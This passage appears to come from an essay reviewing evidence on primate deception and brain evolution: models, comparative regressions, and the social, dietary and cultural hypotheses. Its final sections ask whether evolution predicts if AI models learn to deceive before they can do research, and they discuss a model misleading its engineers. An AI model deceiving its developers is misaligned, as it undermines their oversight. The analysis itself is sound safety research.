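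In this version of the model, deceivers lose their advantage as they spread. Once everybody is a deceiver, nobody helps, but each deceiver still loses 0.1 a round by hiding its cheating from other cheats. An honest defector gains nothing but avoids this loss, so honest defectors take over and cooperation ends. Deception can therefore last only if something limits its spread.

McNally and Jackson suggested that animals get better at spotting deception as they meet more of it. In the simplest version, $q$ equals the proportion of the population that is not deceiving. With the numbers above, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Both types earn 0.35 a round, about a third of what everyone would earn in a group of cooperators, while a new honest defector would earn only 0.15. Deceivers survive here because they are not too common.

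The model does not assume that deception takes a large brain. Any mental effort it requires would be part of $d$, the cost of deceiving. If $d$ were 0.4 instead of 0.1, deceivers could spread only if about 92% of their cheating went unnoticed. If $d$ were as high as the cost of cooperating, even a perfect deceiver would do no better than an honest cooperator. Conditional cooperation can therefore favour deception only if $d$ is below that cost, which limits how demanding deception can be but doesn't show that it is easy.

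### Cooperation compared with neocortex size

McNally and Jackson reasoned that species that cooperate in more ways give deceivers more to exploit, and should therefore deceive more. They tested this on 24 species: three prosimians (lemurs and similar primates), seven monkeys from the Americas, ten from Africa and Asia, and four apes. They took the 1990 catalogue and added later cases by searching the scientific literature for each species' name and the word "deception". They gave each species one point for each of three behaviours reported in it: forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for another's young.

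They then used a phylogenetic regression to estimate how far cooperativeness and neocortex size each predicted deception, allowing for research effort. The equation for the neocortex ratio was:

$$\log(\text{deception records} + 1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{cooperativeness}) + \beta_2(\text{neocortex ratio}) + \beta_3\log(\text{research effort})$$

Adding 1 to the number of records keeps species with none in the analysis, since zero has no logarithm. The table gives the estimates of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample of species to another.

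| Records included | Brain measure | Effect of cooperativeness | Effect of brain measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging animals only | Neocortex ratio | 0.96 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.63) |
| Free-ranging and captive | Neocortex ratio | 0.72 (0.23) | −0.04 (0.43) |
| Free-ranging animals only | Log of neocortex volume | 0.97 (0.36) | 0.34 (0.72) |
| Free-ranging and captive | Log of neocortex volume | 0.69 (0.23) | 0.32 (0.47) |

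Cooperativeness had a statistically significant effect in all four analyses, and neocortex size in none. If the logarithms are natural, each extra form of cooperation multiplies the number of records plus one by about 2.6 in the free-ranging data.

McNally and Jackson's estimates for the brain are too uncertain to refute Byrne and Corp, because the data fit a strong effect of brain size as well as they fit no effect. An estimate plus or minus roughly two standard errors gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the neocortex ratio in free-ranging animals, this range runs from about −0.5 to 2.1. At the bottom of the range, a species whose ratio is higher by one would have about 40% fewer records, and at the top it would have more than eight times as many.

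The estimate from the full data is close to zero, which counts more heavily against the brain-size explanation. Its range, roughly −0.9 to 0.9, excludes the largest effects but still includes the 0.83 estimated from free-ranging animals. Captive animals are easier to watch, but including them gives more weight to species that scientists like to keep and study. For example, de Waal, a very attentive observer, studied the chimpanzees at Arnhem.

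The two studies also asked different questions. Byrne and Corp asked whether species with a larger neocortex deceive more, while McNally and Jackson asked, in effect, whether they deceive more than other species that cooperate in equally many ways. If a larger neocortex lets a species form coalitions, and coalitions create opportunities to cheat, then larger-brained species would deceive more, but brain size would appear to have no effect once the analysis held cooperation constant. Analyzing the same 24 species without the cooperativeness score would help to test this explanation, but all four analyses in the table include the score.

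The cooperativeness score gives a species the same point for food sharing whether its members do it daily or were seen doing it once, and primatologists are more likely to have seen a rare behaviour in a species they have studied for decades. The analysis allows for research effort, but it measures effort by papers published between 1982 and 2012, while much of the catalogue dates from before 1990. The score also doesn't distinguish help that depends on the partner's behaviour, as in the model, from help that animals give regardless, as they may when caring for a relative's infant. McNally and Jackson described the comparison as initial support for their hypothesis, not an authoritative test, and asked for measurements of how much each species cooperates.

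A species' deception rate is a problematic measure of how clever it is, because the rate also seems to depend on how much there is to gain by deceiving.

### One ability among several

Reader and colleagues investigated whether primate intelligence consists of separate abilities that evolved independently, or whether species that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of four behaviours: innovation, learning from others, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food, such as nuts in their shells). They took counts of tactical deception from Byrne and Whiten's catalogue. After adjusting for research effort, they had five measures for 62 species.

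All five measures were correlated with one another, and the correlations between deception and the other four ranged from 0.51 to 0.58. Reader and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that accounts for as much of the variation among species as possible. One combination accounted for 65% of the variation in the five measures. They interpreted it as a general intelligence that differs between species, by analogy with the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores.

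Each measure has a loading, which is its correlation with the combined score. Tool use had the highest loading, at 0.88, and deception the lowest, at 0.74, just below innovation at 0.75. The square of a loading is the share of a measure's variation that the combined score accounts for, which is about 77% for tool use and 55% for deception. When Reader and colleagues allowed for shared ancestry, the loading for deception fell to 0.55, so the combined score accounted for about 30% of its variation. The loadings for tool use, social learning and extractive foraging remained between 0.76 and 0.84.

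Deception might have the lowest loading because it depends more on opportunity than the other behaviours do. In one analysis that allowed for ancestry and included diet and group size, deception contributed about equally to the general score and to a second combination of measures, which rose with group size and fell with the share of fruit in the diet. Reader and colleagues warned against reading much into this apparent "Machiavellian" part of intelligence, because their other analyses did not produce it. A simpler possibility is that the deception counts are less accurate. Random errors weaken correlations, so a badly measured ability would have a low loading even if it depended entirely on general intelligence.

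Reader and colleagues found that the combined score rose with brain size on three of the four measures they tried. It accounted for 35% of the variation in neocortex ratio across species, and 27% after they allowed for ancestry. They found almost no relationship on the fourth measure, which is how much neocortex a species has beyond what the rest of its brain would predict. Lefebvre showed that such measures can disagree badly even though all of them are meant to describe the relative size of the neocortex, and he asked for a systematic comparison before researchers use them to test theories.

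If Reader and colleagues are right, we should expect Byrne and Corp's result whether or not there is anything special about deception. Larger-brained primates use more tools, invent more, learn more from one another and deceive more. As expected, Lefebvre reports that Reader and Laland found a similar link between tool use and the neocortex in 2002. These findings support the idea that deception draws on general ability, but they give no reason to think that it needs more of it than finding a new way to crack a nut does.

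Reader and colleagues also doubted that only large-brained animals are capable of such behaviour. They thought that a larger brain leads to more varied and efficient versions of a broad kind of behaviour, but has less effect on whether a species shows it at all. The drongo, for example, has a small brain but an effective form of deception. The question for a comparative study is therefore how many forms of deception a species has and how well it uses them. A count of records measures this only indirectly, since a species in which many observers saw the same trick would score as highly as one with a large repertoire.

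### Observer bias in the counts

Byrne and Corp, Reader and colleagues, and McNally and Jackson all used the same catalogue, so their analyses are not independent tests. If the catalogue exaggerates how much apes deceive, the exaggeration affects all three. McNally and Jackson added records, but this doesn't make their analysis much more independent, because their results were broadly the same when they used only the original records.

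Adjusting for how much each species has been studied doesn't correct for differences in how willing observers are to call something deception. Suppose chimpanzees and lemurs each do something ambiguous 12 times in every 1,000 hours of observation, and neither ever deceives. If chimpanzee researchers report half of these incidents and lemur researchers report one in twelve, the catalogue will contain six chimpanzee records and one lemur record per 1,000 hours, making chimpanzees look six times as deceptive. If observers expect more of animals with larger brains, this would make brain size and deception appear linked even if they weren't.

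Much of primates' reputation as deceivers came from chimpanzee researchers, who tended to dislike explaining behaviour without reference to minds. In 1988, Whiten and Byrne themselves asked whether chimpanzees were really special or whether studying them attracted scientists keen to find cleverness. They also said they had not tried to collect a representative sample of primates, because nobody yet had the opportunities for observation that this would require. Later researchers used the catalogue to compare species anyway.

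Byrne and Corp, and later McNally and Jackson, let the original observer decide whether an incident counted as deception. McNally and Jackson argued that the people who saw the behaviour were best placed to judge it, which is reasonable because a written description leaves out much of what an observer saw. But each species' total then depends on the standards of the people who study it, and many species are studied by only a handful of people.

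The small number of records also makes species hard to compare. If a species deceives often enough that researchers should expect to see two cases, they will still see none about one time in seven by chance. A species with no records may therefore not deceive, or researchers may have missed its deception by chance or because they hardly watched it. A single enthusiastic observer can also supply most of the records for a species, and in a regression this would look like a difference between species.

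Reader and colleagues checked for bias in several ways. People may be readier to credit great apes with clever behaviour, so the team repeated the analysis without great apes, and the five measures were still correlated. The results were also much the same when they pooled species into genera, to reduce the influence of poorly studied species, and when they used five different measures of research effort. These checks make it unlikely that enthusiasm for apes alone explains the pattern. They can't exclude a milder version of the same bias in studies of monkeys, since researchers may expect more of macaques and capuchins than of species with less of a reputation for cleverness.

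Lefebvre also defends the counts by noting that the combined score from field reports predicts how well primates do in laboratory tests. It accounts for 36% of the variation among 18 kinds of primate, or 23% after allowing for ancestry. He argues that a general bias in field reports might make the five measures agree with one another, but should not make them agree with experiments. This is a strong reply to the idea that the reports are worthless, though it defends the combined score, and deception is the measure most weakly related to that score. Bias could also produce some of the agreement with experiments, because a primatologist who knows that a species does well in them may be quicker to interpret its behavior as deceptive.

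McNally and Jackson's game suggests another way the records could mislead. Deceivers do best when their victims don't notice, and a human observer may not notice either. The most skilful deceptions would be missing from the catalogue, and a species that deceives clumsily might have more records than one that deceives well. Nobody knows how large this effect is. It would tend to hide a link between brain size and deception, whereas observers' expectations would tend to make one appear.

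Better data would come from extending Wheeler's capuchin study, which counted opportunities to deceive as well as apparent deceptions. Researchers could apply the same criteria to a dozen species with different brain sizes, giving each one food that a dominant animal can guard. They would need to allow for differences in how the species give alarms and compete for food, since a species that never calls at feeding places might deceive in some other way. But the experiment would give a deception rate for each species that doesn't depend on which observers chose to send in reports.

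## Whether social manipulation made primate brains larger

Primate brains might have grown for some other reason and made primates better at deceiving as a result, so even perfect counts of deception in every species would not settle whether manipulating companions caused the growth. Researchers have therefore looked for what changed alongside brain size during primate evolution, mostly comparing group size and diet.

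### Group size or diet?

The idea that group life enlarged brains rests mainly on a correlation. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera, or sets of closely related species, and found that those with a higher neocortex ratio lived in larger groups. He proposed that the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of. The number of relationships grows much faster than the group, since $N$ animals form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. A group of 10 has 45 pairs, and a group of 50 has 1,225. Dunbar extended the trend to the human neocortex and estimated a natural group size of about 150 people, now known as Dunbar's number.

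Diet is an older explanation for large primate brains. In 1980, Tim Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey linked brain size to diet and to home range, the area an animal travels over. Ripe fruit is harder to find than leaves, so fruit-eaters may need better memories. Two large studies revived the idea in 2017. DeCasien, Williams and Higham found that diet predicted brain size across 144 species and that sociality did not. Powell, Isler and Barton found that brain size in 99 species was related to diet, home range and whether a species is active by day or by night. Both teams measured the whole brain, whereas Dunbar had measured the neocortex.

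A link between fruit and brain size could mean that finding fruit demands a larger brain, or that fruit supplies the energy for a brain that grew for another reason, possibly a social one. Dunbar and Shultz prefer the second explanation. They treat energy as one of the constraints a lineage must overcome before it can have a large brain, and they criticise studies that enter a cause and a constraint into the same regression as competing causes.

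They rely instead on path analysis, which tests how well different chains of influence fit a set of correlations. Their chain runs from predation risk to group size, then to the mental skills that group life requires, and then to a larger neocortex. Better foraging then helps feed the larger brain. The account is coherent, but it still rests on correlations among living species, and several chains may fit them about equally well.

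### Why the studies disagree

Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, investigated the disagreement by running many analyses that a reasonable researcher might have chosen. They had complete data for 40 species on six factors: the number of females in a group, the number of males, the age at which females mature, life span, how often a species invents new behaviours, and the share of fruit in its diet. Including or leaving out each factor gives $2^6 - 1 = 63$ combinations with at least one factor. They ran all 63 phylogenetic regressions once for the whole brain and once for the neocortex, always allowing for body weight.

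Each factor appears in 32 of the 63 regressions, and the table shows how often it had a statistically significant effect. The table leaves out the number of males because Wartel and colleagues' counts for that factor conflict with the significance levels they report elsewhere.

| Factor | Whole brain (out of 32) | Neocortex (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of females in the group | 4 | 32 |
| Share of fruit in the diet | 26 | 0 |
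| Life span | 26 | 6 |
| Age at which females mature | 2 | 11 |
| Innovation | 0 | 0 |

From the same 40 species, a researcher who measured the neocortex would conclude that group life matters for brain size and eating fruit doesn't, while one who measured the whole brain would usually conclude the opposite.

The factors also overlap, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. If two factors have a correlation of 0.8, including both makes the standard error of each about 1.7 times as large, because $1/\sqrt{1-0.8^2} \approx 1.67$. A factor whose effect was three standard errors from zero when tested alone would then be only 1.8 from zero and no longer significant, even if the estimated effect stayed the same. Wartel and colleagues suspected that overlap explained much of the instability. However, the usual index of overlap was not high enough to cause concern, and the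 further check that pointed to a problem ran poorly. Body size alone also accounted for 94% of the variation in brain size, which leaves little for the other factors to explain.

The results also depend on the choice of data. When Wartel and colleagues repeated the DeCasien team's analysis with fuller data on diet and groups, the link between fruit and brain size was no longer significant. When they kept the original diet and group data but used different brain measurements, group size became significant. They also recalculated Dunbar's number from newer data, allowing for shared ancestry, and it fell from 150 to 22. The 95% prediction interval ran from a millionth of a person to about 310 million people, so neither figure is a reliable estimate.

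The number of females was the only factor that stayed significant in every regression for either brain measure. Wartel and colleagues still advised caution about this result, because researchers have tested so many factors on much the same brains. If six factors had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about 26% of the time ($1 - 0.95^6$). That is a good reason to distrust a factor that is significant once, but a weaker objection to the number of females, which was significant in all 32 combinations, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the factor had no effect) never above 0.015. The link between female group size and the neocortex is probably real, at least in these 40 species.

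### Slow adaptation and larger samples

Most phylogenetic regressions assume that a species' brain adapts immediately to a new way of life, so a lineage that began eating leaves a million years ago would count as fully adapted to leaves. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, estimated the speed of adaptation together with the effects of diet and social life in 128 species. In their best model, brains would take about 190 million years to evolve halfway to the size that suits a new way of life, longer than the 73 million years since those species' last common ancestor. The estimate is very uncertain, but even at its lower limit of about 31 million years, many species' brains would still reflect how their ancestors lived.

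The best model combined diet, mating system and group size, and accounted for 31% of the variation in brain size that remained after allowing for body size. One of the largest increases came when lineages that did not live mainly on leaves moved from a system in which females lived apart, with one male's range overlapping those of several females, to groups in which several males and several females mate with one another. A lineage that had lived in such groups for the whole 73 million years would have a brain about three times as large for its body size as one that had kept the earlier system throughout.

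Eating mainly leaves had the opposite effect. Grabowski and colleagues suggested that leaf-eaters need large guts, which leave less energy for the brain. This would explain the link with diet without assuming that finding fruit takes intelligence. The individual estimates are imprecise, however. For species in which several males and females mate with one another, the estimated effect of switching to leaves was −0.67 on a logarithmic scale (a brain about half the size over the whole period), with a standard error of 0.54.

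Doubling group size went with a brain 2.7% smaller over the whole period. This small effect is the opposite of what Dunbar's idea predicts, and it seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. The social part of the explanation therefore lies in the mating system.

Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found a small effect of group size in the expected direction. In their best model of whole-brain size in 83 primate species, doubling group size went with a brain about 3% larger ($2^{0.043} \approx 1.03$). The model also included diet variety and measures of developmental pace and lifespan. A model without any social measure fitted almost as well, and purely ecological models fitted better than purely social ones. Their best model for the neocortex included diet and home range but no social measure, the reverse of what Wartel and colleagues found. In 85 carnivore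 species, they found no support for a social explanation.

Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, argued that the two sides of the debate measure different things. Among the 44 published analyses they collected, social measures were significantly linked to the neocortex ratio in all six analyses that tested this link, but to relative brain size in only seven of 15. Leaf-eating was associated with a small relative brain size in six of seven analyses. They concluded that the neocortex and absolute brain size reflect mental capacity, while relative brain size mostly reflects how much energy a species has available for its brain.

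This would explain the pattern that Wartel and colleagues found, though not the one that Chambers and colleagues found. Shultz and Dunbar's method also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They combined the studies' results with the formula

$$Z = \frac{\sum w_i Z_i}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}}$$

where $Z_i$ measures how far study $i$'s result is from what chance would produce, and the weight $w_i$ is the square root of the number of species or genera in the study. Suppose three studies of equal size each find a link that chance would produce 8% of the time, so that each $Z_i$ is about 1.4. The combined $Z$ is about 2.4, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. That is correct if the studies are independent. If all three used the same brain measurements, the evidence is hardly better than one study's. Many primate studies do share brain measurements, and Shultz and Dunbar advised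 caution for that reason.

### Group size does not measure manipulation

These comparisons use group size, mating system or how closely group members stay together, and none of them measures how much the animals manipulate one another. A regression on group size would treat two species that live in groups of 30 the same, whether their members mainly groom each other and travel together or often manipulate one another. Even a perfect correlation between group size and neocortex size would therefore support the social brain hypothesis but not the Machiavellian one. The deception rate is the closest measure of manipulation, but its link with neocortex size becomes doubtful once researchers allow for how much species cooperate.

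Shultz and Dunbar included deception in a separate analysis of social and foraging behaviour. They recorded whether 129 species showed each of 11 behaviours, averaged the results within 68 genera and looked for behaviours that tended to occur together. Deception clustered with tool use, innovation, learning from others, extractive foraging, coalitions and policing, in which an animal intervenes in other animals' conflicts. Genera that scored higher on this cluster lived in larger groups and had larger brains in absolute terms, but not relative to body size. Because deception tended to occur with the six other behaviours, the correlation cannot show that deception in particular made brains grow.

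### Social animals with little reason to scheme

Mole-rats offer a way to separate the effects of group life from those of manipulation. In *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018) studied 11 species of these African rodents, all of which live in burrows and eat the underground parts of plants. Three species are solitary. In the most social species, usually only one pair breeds, and most of its offspring stay as helpers. Naked mole-rat colonies can have up to 295 members.

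If larger brains evolve because animals need to recognise companions, bond with a mate and coordinate their work, colonial mole-rats should have larger brains than solitary ones. Kverková and colleagues found no difference in relative brain size, and the solitary species had more neurons in the forebrain. The neocortex ratio fell as group size rose, but this result was no longer significant when the naked mole-rat was excluded.

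Kverková and colleagues reasoned that mole-rat colonies have nearly every feature that might favour a larger brain except manipulation. They therefore suggested that earlier links between social life and brain size must reflect manipulation. A mole-rat helper gains little by outwitting the relatives it lives with, since harming them also hinders the spread of the genes they share.

The finding counts against the idea that group life always enlarges brains, but it is only weak evidence that manipulation enlarges them. Social mole-rats may have small brains because food is scarce where they live and digging takes a lot of energy. Kverková and colleagues also allowed that, if competition mattered, species in which helpers have a better chance of breeding might have larger brains than the most social species. They found no such difference, though they doubted that even mole-rats in those species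 manipulate one another in complicated ways.

They also raised two doubts about the primate evidence. First, predation may favour group living, larger bodies and larger brains all at once, so group size and brain size could rise together without either causing the other. Burrowing mole-rats face fewer predators, which may be why they show no such link. Second, they cited a study by Michael Schillaci, who found that the neocortex ratio in primates rises closely with body size and does not predict group size once body size is taken into account. If so, some of the consistent results for the neocortex ratio may arise because larger animals have larger brains.

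### Why live with rivals?

Dunbar and Shultz's more basic objection to the Machiavellian hypothesis is that exploitation cannot explain why primates live in groups. If companions mainly steal one another's food and mates, an animal would do better to leave, so exploitation would tend to break groups up unless something else kept them together. An animal also does not need a close-knit group to find victims. Hoofed animals gather in large herds on good pasture, yet they do not show Machiavellian behaviour or have especially large brains.

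Defenders of the hypothesis can accept that something else explains why animals live in groups, because the hypothesis is about why brains grew. Predators may have forced animals to live together before rivalry made them cleverer. Herds are also weaker evidence against the hypothesis if most manipulation depends on familiarity. Primates that spend years with the same companions have far more opportunities to use alliances, past favours and reputations against each other than an antelope has against a stranger it meets at a pasture.

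This defence makes the causal claim more modest. If predators forced primates into lasting groups, the animals also had to coordinate their movements and restrain themselves to keep those groups together, and these demands could have enlarged their brains without any manipulation. Manipulation would then be an additional pressure, but the comparisons of living species cannot show how large it was, because the species with the most opportunities to manipulate companions usually also have the most companions to coordinate with.

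### An arms race in a mathematical model

A model can show whether manipulation could have made brains grow, even if it can't show that it did. Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose built one in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006). It works as follows:

1. Genes influence two mental abilities. Learning ability determines how easily an individual picks up a strategy, and cerebral capacity determines how many strategies its brain can hold and use.
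2. Individuals sometimes invent a new strategy for getting the better of rivals, and others can learn it from them.
3. Males use their strategies to compete for mates. Those with better strategies leave more offspring, who inherit the genes that helped their fathers learn and use them.
4. Larger brains are costly, so natural selection also works against them.

In Gavrilets and Vose's model, intelligence evolves in three phases. During the dormant phase, new strategies disappear before they can spread, so a large capacity for storing them is of little use. During the cognitive explosion, learning ability, capacity and the number of strategies in circulation increase together. During the saturation phase, the disadvantages of a large brain stop further growth.

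A simplified calculation shows why strategies might suddenly start to accumulate. Suppose each male who knows a strategy passes it on to $r$ others on average. If $r$ is 0.5, the strategy reaches an average of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ males, including its inventor, before it dies out. If $r$ is 0.9, it reaches 10. Once $r$ is above 1, a strategy can spread through the whole population. A modest improvement in learning can therefore greatly increase how much there is to learn, and so how much a male benefits from a larger brain.

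In the model, significant cognitive abilities evolved within 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 200,000 to 400,000 years for an animal with 20-year generations. Capacity evolved faster and increased more than learning ability. This answers a possible objection that competition among group members would be too weak or too slow to enlarge brains.

However, the model assumes the relationship that the hypothesis depends on, that males with better strategies win more mates and that a larger brain lets a male use more strategies, so its results only show what follows if this is true. The comparative evidence gives little sign that competition among males mattered most. In the regression that Wartel and colleagues selected as the best for the neocortex, species with more females per group had a larger neocortex, while those with more males had a slightly smaller one, though the latter effect was not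 quite significant. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the model, but it does not refute it, because the number of males is an imperfect measure of rivalry. The strategies also need not involve deception, since a male could win mates by choosing allies well.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner later tested the role of competition among individuals more strictly in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018). They used estimates of the energy needed to grow and maintain a brain to calculate what brain and body size would evolve under different mixtures of challenges. The mixture that produced brains and bodies of human size was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which is central to the Machiavellian hypothesis, seemed to have been unimportant.

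These percentages describe the mixture that makes the model fit, so they depend on how the model converts brain tissue into skill. They are also estimates for the human lineage and do not explain why monkeys and apes already had large brains. Still, competition between individuals did not produce a human-sized brain in the model, although the model allowed for that result.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage without natural selection acting directly on brain size. In the model, brains grew because genes that affected them also affected the later development of eggs in the ovaries, which was under selection. This genetic connection arose when individuals faced a challenging environment and, apparently, could draw on knowledge that built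 up over generations. If this is right, the brain may have tripled in size without natural selection directly favouring greater intelligence. The size of the human brain would be a poor guide to how hard any particular task, including deception, was for our ancestors.

### Learning from companions instead of outwitting them

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals learn from one another. Each generation adds to a shared stock of useful knowledge, such as how to process a food or make a tool. As that stock grows, a brain that can learn and store more of it becomes more useful, and better learners then add still more. This feedback resembles the one in Gavrilets and Vose's model, where strategies also pass from one individual to another. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* argues that their model, despite its name, describes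 cultural brain evolution.

That article also tested the two hypotheses against each other, with 280 children aged about three to seven in Vancouver. Each child watched two adults play a game in which one divided four stickers between two baskets and the other chose a basket. The child then took the first adult's place for four rounds against the same opponent. A strategic child would use the opponent's earlier choices. If the opponent always took the basket with fewer stickers, for example, the child should offer unequal baskets and collect the larger share.

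The children mostly copied the adult they had watched, even when this sometimes earned them fewer stickers. Those who were better at understanding other minds copied fewer irrelevant actions, such as tapping each sticker twice, but they were no better at exploiting the opponent. The researchers concluded that children use their understanding of minds mainly to learn from others, as the cultural hypothesis predicts.

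This evidence about evolution is suggestive but indirect. The adults' demonstration also explained the game, so the children may have thought they were supposed to play it the same way. An ability can also first appear in childhood for one purpose and matter more to adults for another, and success in competing for mates depends on what adults do. The experiment tested only a narrow version of the Machiavellian hypothesis, in which people compete to out-reason one another, and left out the alliances that Byrne and Whiten included.

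Dunbar and Shultz are also sceptical of the cultural hypothesis because, like the Machiavellian one, it doesn't explain why primates live in groups. They note that many primate species show no innovations and a few show a lot, whereas brain size varies gradually across the order. Learning from others may therefore explain the brains of great apes and humans better than those of most monkeys. New behaviour also spreads more slowly in primate groups than it would if everyone mixed freely, because the animals associate mainly with a few preferred companions.

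Dunbar and Shultz also cite a study of baboons in which females who came closer to an ideal diet as yearlings lived longer and had more offspring. They infer that baboons learn their most important foraging skills before weaning, which leaves less to learn from the wider group later. This is a weak objection, because the study followed only six females and an infant could learn a good deal from its mother before weaning.

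Animals can learn from one another how to manipulate companions, so social learning and manipulation could both help explain large primate brains. A young animal can copy a successful trick without the ingenuity needed to invent it. If primates acquired many of their tactics this way, their large brains may reflect how much they had to learn, while each deception was fairly easy for an animal that had seen it done.

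## Whether evolution predicts the order in which AI models gain abilities

Even if manipulating companions did make primate brains grow, an argument about AI would still have to connect the evolution of brains to the training of models. Nobody seems to have published such an argument about deception in full, so the version below is a reconstruction.

Writers on AI have used the same evidence in other ways. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) treats the primate arms race as a method for building AI, in which artificial agents compete and each one's improvement forces the others to improve. Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, mentioned on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that social animals have larger brains on average, while arguing that larger AI models would be more capable. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) starts from the idea that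 intelligence evolved for social life and concludes that reasoning and problem-solving are by-products of social skill. If that is right, we should expect social skill to come before reasoning, which is the opposite of the order the argument about AI depends on.

The argument set out earlier assumed that models acquire abilities roughly in order of cognitive difficulty. The evolutionary case for that assumption runs as follows:

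1. Evolution paid a high price, in brain tissue and time, for the ability to deceive.
2. An ability that was costly for evolution is difficult in itself.
3. An ability that is difficult in itself is also costly to produce by training.
4. Developers increase the size and training of their models gradually, so models gain costlier abilities later.

Models will be able to do useful work such as research before they can deceive competently only if the useful work takes less training to learn. Let $E_d$ and $E_r$ be the amounts of selection it took to evolve deception and research ability, and let $k_d$ and $k_r$ be the amounts of training that correspond to one unit of selection for each. The condition for research is then $k_r E_r < k_d E_d$. If deception took ten times as much selection as research ability, but each unit of selection for deception corresponds to only a twentieth as much training,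 then deception takes half as much training and comes first.

### What evolution's costs measure

Evolution can take a long time to do something simple. According to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. For an animal with 20-year generations, that is 17,500 years, not counting the wait for the mutation to appear. Evolution also misses designs that are easy for an engineer. It has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because half a wheel is rarely useful, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it. Yudkowsky concludes that engineers should find intelligence no harder to build than evolution did. This sets an upper limit on the difficulty for engineers, but the argument about deception needs a lower limit, and wheels show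 that something hard for evolution can be easy for engineers.

Brains also burden animals in ways that don't apply to AI developers. Shulman gave the example of a small animal with a 50% chance of dying every three months. Only about one in a thousand would survive a childhood of 30 months ($0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$), so such an animal gains little from a brain that takes that long to train. A developer, by contrast, pays roughly ten times as much to train a model for ten times as long. An animal's brain also competes for energy with its muscles and immune system. Hunger, disease and predators therefore account for part of the burden of having a primate brain.

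*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) describes another difference. The human genome is far too small to specify the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution can only have shaped the brain's layout, instincts and learning rules, and the rest comes from each person's experience. The evolution of social skill was therefore more like searching for a better learning method than like training a model. Once researchers find such a method, every later model can use it.

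A defender of the argument could reply that the amount of tissue still matters. If deceiving a companion takes many neurons, however plentiful food is, then a small model should not be able to do it. A little evidence suggests that the number of neurons matters across very different brains. AI Impacts, a research group, gave 83 people anonymous descriptions of the wild behaviour of two primates and two parrots. One primate and one parrot had about 1.5 billion neurons each, and the other two had about 3 billion. The participants rated the larger-brained pair as more intelligent, mostly because those animals used tools, but did not rate primates above parrots or parrots above primates. This is a weak test because it covers only four species and relies on laypeople's impressions. But even if deception needs a large network, the argument also requires research to need a smaller one, and no animal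 with a smaller brain than ours does research.

### What the evolutionary record can show about difficulty

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) carefully examines one such inference, that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. Its main objection is that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if that takes so much luck that it happens on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life.

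This effect also makes it hard to judge difficulty from dates. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Somebody must pick five locks in a row, which take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about people who finish all five within an hour. Those people will have spent about as long on the 1-hour lock as on the 100-hour lock. Even if a lock took a million years on average, they would have spent only 0.2 or 0.3 hours on it. If outwitting companions was a necessary step towards human intelligence, the time our ancestors took to develop that ability is equally weak evidence of how hard it was.

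Abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry are more informative, because humans would exist whether or not those abilities had evolved. Shulman and Bostrom point out that crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago, make tools and use deception to protect their food stores. An ability that evolved separately in such distant animals is unlikely to have needed extraordinary luck, at least once nervous systems existed. The cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from ours even earlier, is further evidence of this. The evolutionary record therefore limits how hard deception can be, but it sets no similar limit for research, which only humans do.

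Shulman and Bostrom also describe reasons for caution:

- Research may look unique because humans drove out their closest rivals and left no room for another species to develop it.
- A clever animal's methods may not extend to harder problems, just as a chess program's methods are little use outside chess. A crow that misleads other crows may have nothing that a model could build on to mislead an engineer.
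- The gap between chimpanzees and humans may contain little that is very hard. Shulman and Bostrom define a "hard step" as one that would take longer than the Earth's whole habitable period on average. Given how much of that period probably remains, their model suggests that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

That last result best supports the view that research comes early, though a single hard step could be enough to delay it. The result also depends on the disputed principle that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Some philosophers add a rule that favours theories on which more observers exist. Under that rule, it is almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, whatever the evolutionary record shows.

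Shulman and Bostrom also tried to convert evolution's work into computing power. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, and they could not tell whether a clever engineer would reduce this by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Much of this uncertainty would cancel out in a comparison of two abilities, because it would affect both conversion rates, $k_d$ and $k_r$, in the same way. The argument fails only if these rates differ, or if research took evolution at least as much work as deception.

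### The difficulty of deception depends on the detector

An arms race like the one in the model by Gavrilets and Vose can make deception very costly without making any particular deception difficult. Let $s$ be the deceiver's skill and $v$ the detector's, and suppose for illustration that the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-v)}}$$

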